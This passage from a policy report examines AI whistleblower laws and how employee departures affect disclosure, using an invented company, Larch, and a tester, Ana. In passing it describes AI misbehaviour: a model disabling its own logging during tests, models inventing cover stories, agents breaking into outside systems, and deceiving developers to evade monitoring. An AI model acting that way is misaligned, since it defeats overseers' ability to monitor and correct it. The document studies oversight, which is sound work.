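| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | Employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders, some relatives and colleagues | Breaches of the AI Act | Company, national authorities, AI Office; the public in limited cases | Depends on national law |
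| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law; security weaknesses; unanswered dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Job back, double lost pay, damages |

Congress could also weaken the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the override cancelled SB 53's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks, an employee who reported a company for breaking its framework might no longer be reporting a violation, even if the general whistleblower laws survived. However, a federal duty of care could make some dangerous releases illegal, which would give employees new violations to report.

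### One skipped test, before and after leaving

Ana's case can show how much depends on timing. After the next model switched off its log in 6 of 200 trial runs, Larch dropped the second round of tests that its safety policy required. Suppose Larch is based in San Francisco, has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and published this policy as the framework that SB 53 requires.

Ana is well protected if she reports the dropped tests while she works at Larch. Larch breaks the law by ignoring its framework, so she doesn't have to show that anyone could die. She may tell her manager, the Attorney General or both. A colleague in sales who saw the logs could report the same violation under the state's general law. Larch must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, and if Larch falsely claims there that it followed its framework, Ana can report that too.

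Suppose she resigns and contacts the Attorney General three months later. SB 53 protects an "employee" and doesn't mention former ones, so a court would have to decide whether it still covers her. Larch can no longer dismiss her, but it could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, exclude her from a share sale or complain to her new employer. She might win in court if Larch did any of these things, but she can't be sure of that when she decides whether to contact the Attorney General.

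A 2016 federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, lets anyone, including former employees, give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It protects her against a trade-secret claim, but not against losing a chance to sell her shares.

The answer changes if Ana worked in another state or in Europe.

| Law | What Ana must have good reason to believe | Report while employed | Report three months after leaving |
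|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Larch broke its own framework | Protected | Unclear |
| New York Labor Law 740 | The release is a substantial and specific danger | Protected, usually after she tells a supervisor | Protected |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | The release is a substantial and specific danger | Protected | Unclear, but Larch may not interfere with her new job |
| EU directive | Larch breached the AI Act | Protected | Protected |
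| Proposed federal act | Larch failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Would be protected | Would be protected |

From 2028, employees in Illinois will also be able to report a company for breaking its own framework, because SB 315 will start requiring frameworks that year.

Ana would be wise to report before she resigns, at least in California. Even an email to her manager would be a protected report made while she was an employee. If Larch punished her for it after she left, she would have a stronger claim than if she had first spoken up after leaving. The law therefore gives worried staff a reason to report internally before they leave, which slightly weakens the thinning hypothesis. This doesn't help people who learn only after leaving that what they saw was important.

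### When a dangerous decision breaks no law

Ana's protection in California depends heavily on how Larch worded its policy. Suppose the policy promised only to "consider further tests as appropriate", and the launch team considered them for five minutes and decided against them. Larch has then kept its promise, so Ana has no violation to report.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. They concluded that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Companies also have an incentive to make their frameworks vaguer, because doing so leaves their staff with fewer violations to report.

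Ana could still try to report a danger under SB 53, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that Larch's activities created a specific and substantial danger from a *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model would also have to cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

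A model that switches off its log might be starting to escape control, but six test runs don't show that it could kill 50 people. LawAI worries that potential whistleblowers will keep quiet because they can't estimate the harm, and notes that under the law's wording, a risk of 49 deaths seems too small to report. It contrasts this rule with New York's, under which a significant danger to even one person can be enough. Ana would have a much better chance in New York, though the log result might still not be specific enough for a court there.

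Reports about products have a similar problem. Child exploitation, one of Ryan Beiermeister's concerns at OpenAI, is extremely serious but is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. An executive in her position would need to point to a violation of another law.

SB 53 may not require a developer to report a break-in by its AI agents. Koch and two co-authors list several systems that OpenAI's agents entered after the Hugging Face attack, including a German-language wiki and an Australian Medicare site, and write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, but an incident usually qualifies only if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also qualifies, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic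 risk. An employee who knew about an unreported break-in that hurt nobody might have had no violation of SB 53 to report.

However, SB 53 requires only that an employee have reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, even if she turns out to be wrong. If Larch secretly changed its framework the day before the release, it would have 30 days to publish the new version. Ana could still reasonably rely on the old one, because it would be the only version she had seen.

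Protection also doesn't guarantee that a report will have any effect. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear power to step in when a company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, also lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. If Ana expects an official to read her report and do nothing, she may think a journalist would be more useful, despite the greater risk.

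There are good reasons for a high threshold. If employees could send the state confidential files about any vague worry, officials would have far more to read and more people would see trade secrets. But California could have adopted the standard that New York and Illinois already use, which lets employees in all industries report substantial and specific dangers.

### Reporting inside the company

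SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to show it to that person. A channel like this might make precautions such as Ilya Sutskever's self-deleting email less necessary, if staff trusted it.

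Employees might have reason to be careful about using the channel. LawAI found that they can use it with only a good-faith belief that something is wrong, but need reasonable cause for that belief to be legally protected from retaliation. Suppose a junior tester at Larch has an honest but poorly supported suspicion and reports it anonymously. If Larch works out who the tester is, the tester may have no claim under SB 53. New employees who have seen only part of the evidence are the most likely to be in this position, and they may need the channel most if a senior colleague like Ana has left.

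In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reported that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Several competitors still had not done so in January 2026. A company's reporting channel may be good even if its rules are unpublished, but job applicants and legislators can't check it, and former employees may not know whether they can still use it.

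A reporting channel also needs to reach someone who can overrule the launch team, and few companies describe such a person. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score was zero for having an executive dedicated to risk. Seven of the 12 also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who work for the company but report separately from the people whose work they check.

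Those scores measure what companies wrote in 2025, not how they behaved, and some companies have changed their frameworks since. A company might handle complaints well without describing the process in a safety framework. Still, if Ana's report goes to a manager whose bonus depends on the release date, anonymity won't help much. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company combining the best practices of all 12 would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

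### Help from outside organisations

Working out which of these laws applies is difficult, and an employee who asks the company's lawyers can reveal that she is thinking of reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets employees anonymously ask an independent expert whether something is as worrying as it looks, without revealing confidential details. Ana could ask whether it is normal for a model to switch off its log in 3% of test runs. She might neither report nor resign if the expert told her it was harmless, and she would have better grounds for a report if the expert was alarmed.

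Psst, another nonprofit, offers an encrypted online "safe" where people in the technology industry can leave information. They can ask Psst's lawyers for help immediately or wait to see whether somebody else leaves something similar. Waiting means they don't have to be the first to come forward, which can be the hardest part.

This could matter for departures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five testers at Larch know about the six logs, and each has a 2% chance of disclosing them alone in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 10%. Suppose each also has a 15% chance of leaving an account in the safe, which lawyers may use only if a second person leaves one too. The chance of two or more accounts is about 16%. But if Ana left her own account there when she resigned, only one of the five has to add another, and the chance rises to about 56%. Her departure would make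 her colleagues' accounts much more likely to come out, even if they were no more willing to leave one. The effect would be smaller if testers who knew each other all stayed away for the same reason.

Organisations like these can't change what the law protects. If Ana copied the logs before leaving, a lawyer might advise her to give them only to the Attorney General. That advice could reduce leaks and increase the number of reports that a regulator can use.

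### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI opened another route by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Koch notes that both companies had also promised the White House in September to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and that President Trump called this commitment "morally binding".

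If outside evaluators worked on site at an AI company, a worried employee could tell them about a failed test without leaking anything. If Larch had such evaluators, Ana could show the six logs to one who understood them and could ask for the other 194, whereas a reporter would have to rely on her account. The evaluator would still be there after Ana resigned, so Larch would keep some of her knowledge.

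This works only if employees know what they may say. Tomek Korbak said that OpenAI dismissed him over his contact with METR, so an OpenAI employee would want written permission before showing an evaluator anything sensitive. A report to METR is not a protected disclosure under any of the American laws in the table, because METR is neither a government body nor the employee's manager.

The companies also keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated how quickly the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because publishing it could have helped other developers speed up, so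 readers could not check the estimate themselves.

That is still more than most leaks provide. The sources who told Axios in November that some models had invented cover stories gave no test results. An evaluator could find out how often this happened and publish at least part of the answer. Embedded evaluators could replace some leaks about models, tests and incidents if they hear about the problem early enough. But an evaluator's report may take weeks and then wait for the company to review it, while a leak can appear in a day, so Ana might still call a reporter if Larch plans to release its model on Friday.

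Evaluators are much less likely to replace leaks about executives, employment contracts or politics, because these subjects lie outside their normal work. For example, former employees gave Vox OpenAI's exit documents in 2024. An evaluator testing models would have had no reason to ask for those documents, and OpenAI would have had little reason to hand them over.

Evaluators could also hear from people who would never have leaked to the press. Suppose Larch's 50 informed employees produce one press leak a year, and the evaluators' arrival reduces that to one every two years. If one in ten of the 50 tells the evaluators something useful each year, the evaluators receive five disclosures a year. Someone who counted only press leaks would then think staff had become more secretive.

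The evaluators have little legal protection if they disclose more than their agreement allows. LawAI points out that SB 53 gives them none. The proposed federal act protects contractors only against a company that pays them for their work, so it might not help a METR employee who reported Anthropic to Congress. Anthropic could not fire that employee, but it could end the access that made the report possible, unless the agreement prevented this.

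Illinois will add a more formal check in 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. SB 315 entitles the auditor to everything reasonably necessary for the job and requires a report on any material departure from the company's framework. The dropped second round of tests at Larch is the kind of thing an auditor should find, whether or not Ana still works there. But the model could have been in use for months before the annual audit.

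## What other industries show, and how the effect could be measured

AI companies' reporting channels should by now have records of how many staff raise concerns and when, but hardly any are public. Most data on how employees decide to report come from banks, hospitals, factories and government agencies. None of the studies below tracked what happened after a safety researcher resigned, though several measured one part of how a resignation could affect whistleblowing.

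### Reporting before and after leaving

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines past whistleblowing cases to help governments design a whistleblower programme for AI. The cases were drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. They date from 1978 to 2020 and range from fraud to intelligence leaks. Beri spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields.

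At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 77% made their first report while they still worked there. That is 23 of the 27 or 28 insiders, so at most five can have first reported after leaving. In these cases, leaving rarely enabled someone to speak up for the first time.

It may have had more effect on where people reported. Half of the first reports went outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of the last ones. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. Some had therefore probably left by the time they made their last report, but the paper doesn't give the number.

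The sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, a serious limitation that Beri and Baker acknowledge. Neither list would include someone who resigned and said nothing, or someone whose manager quietly fixed the problem. The study therefore can't show what share of people who leave go on to disclose something, which is the number that matters most for the strengthening hypothesis.

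The SEC pays rewards for useful tips, and its figures include less famous whistleblowers. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Announces More than $20 Million in Whistleblower Awards* (2017) reports that about 62% of award recipients were current or former insiders. Of the current and former employees, nearly 83% said they had already reported internally or understood that supervisors or compliance staff knew about the problem. These recipients were also successful whistleblowers, so the same caution applies. But if AI company staff behave similarly, the people most likely to disclose something after leaving are those who had already complained internally, and the company had a chance to respond before they left.

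Reporting can also cause exits. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly because of what they revealed. A simple year-by-year comparison of exits and disclosures could make such exits look like causes of disclosure.

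### The fear of losing a job

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) estimates how the fear of dismissal affects whistleblowing by using large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely.

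An earlier draft, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. That is a substantial effect, but much smaller than in the earlier calculation for Larch, where leaving raised Ana's yearly chance of making an external disclosure from 2% to 30%. A 36.9% increase would raise it only to about 2.7%. If leavers are many times more likely to disclose than stayers, most of the difference must come from something else, such as how worried they were before they left or how many reporters call them.

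AI staff may react more strongly than the workers in that study, because unemployment benefits replace only part of a wage, while a tester at Larch might have $2 million in shares to lose. But leaving doesn't remove every threat. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as fairly tight-knit, so someone who leaves but wants another job in it has reason to stay on good terms with people.

Money can also encourage employees to report wrongdoing. A US law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. In healthcare, where such cases are common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% in other industries. The AI laws and bills described earlier compensate people for retaliation but don't offer them a share of any fine.

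### When internal reports fall

There is some evidence that companies with more internal whistleblowing reports get into less legal trouble. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, they found that firms with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. These firms also had fewer external reports to regulators, according to FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, based on an interview with Welch.

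This makes the loss of internal reports when someone like Ana leaves a company look more serious. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a large number of internal reports doesn't necessarily mean that a firm has more problems, and may show that its managers are trying to deal with them early. If internal reports at an AI company fell after a wave of resignations, the drop alone would not show that safety had improved.

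The result is a correlation, however. A well-run firm might both encourage complaints and break fewer laws, in which case the complaints might prevent very little. The reports also dealt with matters such as theft and harassment, which managers usually know how to investigate. A report that a model might be deceiving its testers is harder to resolve, even for willing managers.

### Whether exits and reports spread

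Resignations seem to spread among colleagues. *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) studied 45 branches of a bank and more than 1,000 departments of a hospitality company. People were more likely to quit when their coworkers had weak ties to their jobs. The researchers thought this was partly because employees saw and heard colleagues looking for other work. A later review, *The turnover contagion process*, calls the evidence that turnover leads to more turnover abundant.

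*Who Is Leaving and Why?* (Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson, 2023) compared different kinds of exit using data on over a million employees, according to Business Insider's *Do more colleagues quit when a high performer leaves the company* (2023). A summary in LSE Business Review reports that resignations, dismissals and layoffs all made others in the same work group more likely to leave, and that high performers tended to follow other high performers.

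Dismissals usually had a small, brief effect on resignations and sometimes reduced them, because colleagues were often glad to see a disruptive person go. But UBC's *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits* adds that when a company dismisses a high performer without clear justification, other high performers start to leave. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni could have either effect, depending on whether their colleagues believe the company's account.

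If one departure leads to others, counting only the first understates both the gain in external disclosures and the loss of internal reports. In the Larch example, each person who follows Ana out adds another 0.28 expected external disclosures a year and removes another 0.4 internal reports, assuming that this person is as willing to speak as she is and that the remaining staff don't react.

The people who stay may also talk to each other less. In *Exit Ripple Effects*, Gamba, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied instant messages at a company where about 40,000 people left in 2021. They compared the colleagues each leaver had been in touch with some weeks before leaving to a matched group. After the departure, those colleagues exchanged fewer messages and had fewer connections with one another. These declines were worse during a stressful period when new regulations threatened much of the company's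 business, although some individuals ended up better placed in the wider network.

This supports the idea that a departure can disrupt the conversations in which a junior tester learns that others share a worry. But the researchers could not tell resignations from dismissals, and they measured how much people communicated, not whether they raised concerns. They also cite older research by Krackhardt and Porter, who found that a departure can make the colleagues who stay more committed.

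No published study appears to have measured whether one employee's resignation or whistleblowing makes colleagues report more. The nearest evidence is *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, a preliminary draft by Heese and Leonelli (2025) about the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator for workplace safety. OSHA issued a press release about a violation only if the fine was above a certain amount, so Heese and Leonelli could compare counties where OSHA had publicised a violation with counties in the same state where the fine had been too small for a press release.

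After a press release, tips from the same industry and county rose by about 15%. A typical industry in a county produced 0.91 tips a month, so this meant about 0.83 extra tips over six months. The effect then disappeared. The extra tips led to more inspections, and the inspectors found more violations.

The increase mostly followed press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme and those that news outlets covered. It was also concentrated in states with strong unions, where employees may have been less afraid of retaliation. These details suggest that publicity worked because workers learned where to report and saw that the regulator would act. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had far more readers than any OSHA press release, but it didn't include a place to report or evidence that a regulator would act. The New York City Council's later invitation to current employees was closer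 to what worked for OSHA.

Some organisations have had one whistleblower after another. In at least 67% of the cases that Beri and Baker collected, someone had already blown the whistle on the same organisation, and in at least 53% someone did so again later. Whistleblowers may inspire one another, but the median organisation had about 38,000 employees, and one that size could easily have several unconnected whistleblowers over a few decades.

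### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen's departure from Facebook in 2021 is a useful comparison because, unlike most people who have left AI companies, she disclosed a large collection of internal documents. She was a product manager who had worked on the civic integrity team, which dealt with threats to elections. Facebook broke up the team in December 2020. Haugen then copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion, much of it open to employees across the company, and left in May 2021.

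The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on the documents that September. In early October Haugen revealed her name on television and testified to a Senate subcommittee. Her lawyers also sent complaints to the SEC.

It is hard to say how much of this to attribute to her exit. The public learned about the documents after she left, so a count by publication date would classify them as a former employee's disclosure. But she decided to gather them and was in contact with a reporter while she still worked there. Leaving made it easier for her to speak under her own name, but she already had the evidence, unlike a researcher who resigns first and looks for proof afterwards.

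Haugen's disclosure also made it harder for other employees to do the same. The New York Times reported in October 2021 that Facebook was making some internal discussion groups on safety and elections private to limit leaks. Employees outside those groups lost access to the kind of material she had copied.

Another former employee sent the SEC a sworn statement that October. Arturo Béjar, a consultant who had once led engineering work on user safety, emailed Mark Zuckerberg about harm to teenagers on the day Haugen testified, though the timing doesn't prove that she prompted him. The public heard about his email only in November 2023, so a count of internal reports based on 2021 press coverage would have missed it.

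### How AI companies differ

AI companies have far fewer staff than Facebook had, or than most organisations in Beri and Baker's sample, so one departure can remove a larger share of the people who know about a problem. Employees with large equity stakes also have more to lose by speaking up than most of the workers in the OSHA studies did.

AI differs most from other industries in what there is to report. A missing guardrail on a building site breaks a rule, and an inspector can go and see it. But a model that switches off its log may break no law and never hurt anyone, and an official who hears about it may have no way to check.

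Dyck and colleagues started with frauds that had come to light and traced who had exposed them. There is no similar list of dangerous decisions at AI companies, so nobody can say what share of them employees reported.

### A test for AI companies

A better test would count reports directly. It could count them for each team at each company every month, because company totals might hide a fall in reports on the leaver's own team. For every exit, researchers would need the date when colleagues heard about it, which may be weeks before the person's last day. They would also record whether the person resigned or lost their job, and whether they gave safety as a reason. They would have to include departures that nobody announced, which profiles on a professional networking site could reveal. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos used such a site in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* to study what happened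 to whistleblowers' careers.

Researchers would also need a separate count of each kind of report.

| What to count | Who could supply it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reports | The company, or an auditor with access to its records | A new hotline or policy can change the number |
| Protected disclosures | Regulators | Agencies may publish only totals, long afterwards |
| Leaks | Reporters, or the company's own investigators | Most sources stay hidden, and one leak can lead to several articles |
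| Public warnings | Anyone who reads posts, letters and interviews | Well-known people attract more notice |

Researchers should also count reports from people who left separately from those from people who stayed, and divide each count by the number of people in that group. Without that division, a team that shrinks from 20 people to 10 would seem to have become more secretive even if each person reported as often as before.

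A comparison company can show what might have happened without the exit. Suppose Larch and Alder, another invented company, have teams of similar size. Larch's staff make 10 internal reports in the quarter before Ana resigns and 12 in the quarter after. Alder's staff make 8 and then 13, perhaps because staff at both companies had read about a break-in by another developer's model. If Larch would otherwise have seen the same increase of 5 as Alder, Ana's exit reduced its reports by 3, although Larch's figures alone would suggest that her exit encouraged reporting.

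With many teams and months, researchers could estimate the same thing with an equation:

*Y* = *a* + *m* + *bE* + *cI* + *dP* + error

*Y* is the number of reports per person on a team in a given month. *a* accounts for lasting differences between teams, and *m* for anything that affects every company in that month. *E* is 1 for a set period after an exit and 0 otherwise, *I* measures recent safety incidents at the company, and *P* measures press attention. The goal is to estimate *b*, the change in reports after an exit.

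Researchers should date incidents (*I*) by when staff found out, not by when the news became public. Press attention is harder to control for. In *Minority Whistleblowers*, Sussek (2023) found that safety complaints rose during Pride Month in US counties where LGBTQ+ employees lacked explicit legal protection, compared with counties where they had it, although there was no sign that workplaces had become more dangerous. Attention can therefore increase reporting even when there is no new problem to report. But a resignation also creates attention, which may be how it encourages colleagues to report, so controlling for all press attention may remove part of the resignation's effect. Researchers could control only for attention in the months before the resignation, and publish the results with and without that control.

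Choosing a comparison company would also be difficult. After Coxon left Anthropic, at least one OpenAI employee called for the industry to slow down. The resignation may have affected staff at both companies, so using OpenAI as the comparison could understate its effect on warnings. A company whose staff have few links to Anthropic would avoid this problem but might differ from it in too many other ways.

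Researchers would also have to account for alarming results, which can cause both resignations and reports. Vesting dates could help, since some people leave soon after a block of their shares vests. If two teams are similar but only one has a member whose shares vest in March, that person's departure in March may have little to do with what the teams saw that month. A share sale open to the whole company would be less useful, because it would also enrich the people who stay and perhaps make them less afraid of dismissal.

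The test would need a lot of data. In the earlier example, Ana's exit raised expected external disclosures from 1 a year to 1.28. Suppose disclosures occur independently, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 228 years of data from companies with such an exit and another 228 from companies without one. With six companies to study, that would take 76 years. OSHA's data are much easier to work with because, as Sussek notes, the agency received almost 60,000 complaints in 2016 alone.

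Internal reports are more frequent, which makes a large change much easier to detect. In an earlier example, five of Larch's most worried employees left, and expected internal reports fell from 20 a year to 15.5. Detecting that drop would take about 14 company-years of data on each side of the comparison, or less than five years with six companies. A fall from 20 to 19.6 after one typical exit would still be far too small to detect.

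The number of concerns employees report internally is the count most likely to show whether departures affect whistleblowing, but outsiders can't see it. Boards should already have at least some of the numbers from the quarterly updates that California's SB 53 requires. If the companies agreed, the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could publish quarterly totals without revealing what anyone reported. A confidential survey of everyone who left a safety team in a given year, including those who never spoke publicly, could also show what share of them disclosed anything.

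### Why press counts mislead

Counting news articles would be much easier, but the result could be badly wrong. Suppose staff leak four documents a year both before and after a famous resignation, but editors think only one of the four is worth an article before it and three are afterwards. The number of articles would triple even though staff were leaking no more.

News reports also leave out most of what regulators receive. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. Even when a scandal becomes public, the source may stay anonymous. Dyck and colleagues found that in 45% of the cases where an employee exposed a fraud, the employee had not come forward by name.

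The press can also credit the wrong person. Many people know Sherron Watkins as the Enron whistleblower, and her information was important, but Dyck and colleagues concluded that the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal had started the process that exposed the fraud. A study of whether one disclosure leads to another has to establish the order in which people spoke, because the best-known person was not always the first.

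### California's yearly figures

One official count of employee reports should appear soon. California's SB 53 requires the state's Attorney General to send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report, beginning on 1 January 2027, with anonymised and combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The State of California's page tracking this requirement, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first due date but no filed report yet.

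Even the total number of reports would be useful. If, for example, the Attorney General reviewed 40 reports in 2026 but few employees publicly disclosed test results that year, press coverage would have missed a great deal of whistleblowing. Outsiders could not learn this any other way, because SB 53 exempts the individual reports from public records requests.

But a yearly total could not show whether exits had any effect. It would leave out concerns that employees raised only with their managers, federal agencies or reporters. The law doesn't require the Attorney General to name the companies, give the months reports arrived, or say whether the people who made them had since left. The office could add some of this, for example by dividing the total into quarters, but it must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. If there were only a few reports, even a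 quarterly figure might help a company work out who had made one.

The same law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, also from January 2027. The summary could help researchers control for incidents, although it will leave out many break-ins that hurt nobody.

Zero reports would be the hardest result to interpret. Covered employees might have seen nothing serious enough to report, might not have trusted the Attorney General to act, or might have taken their concerns to a manager and received a satisfactory answer.
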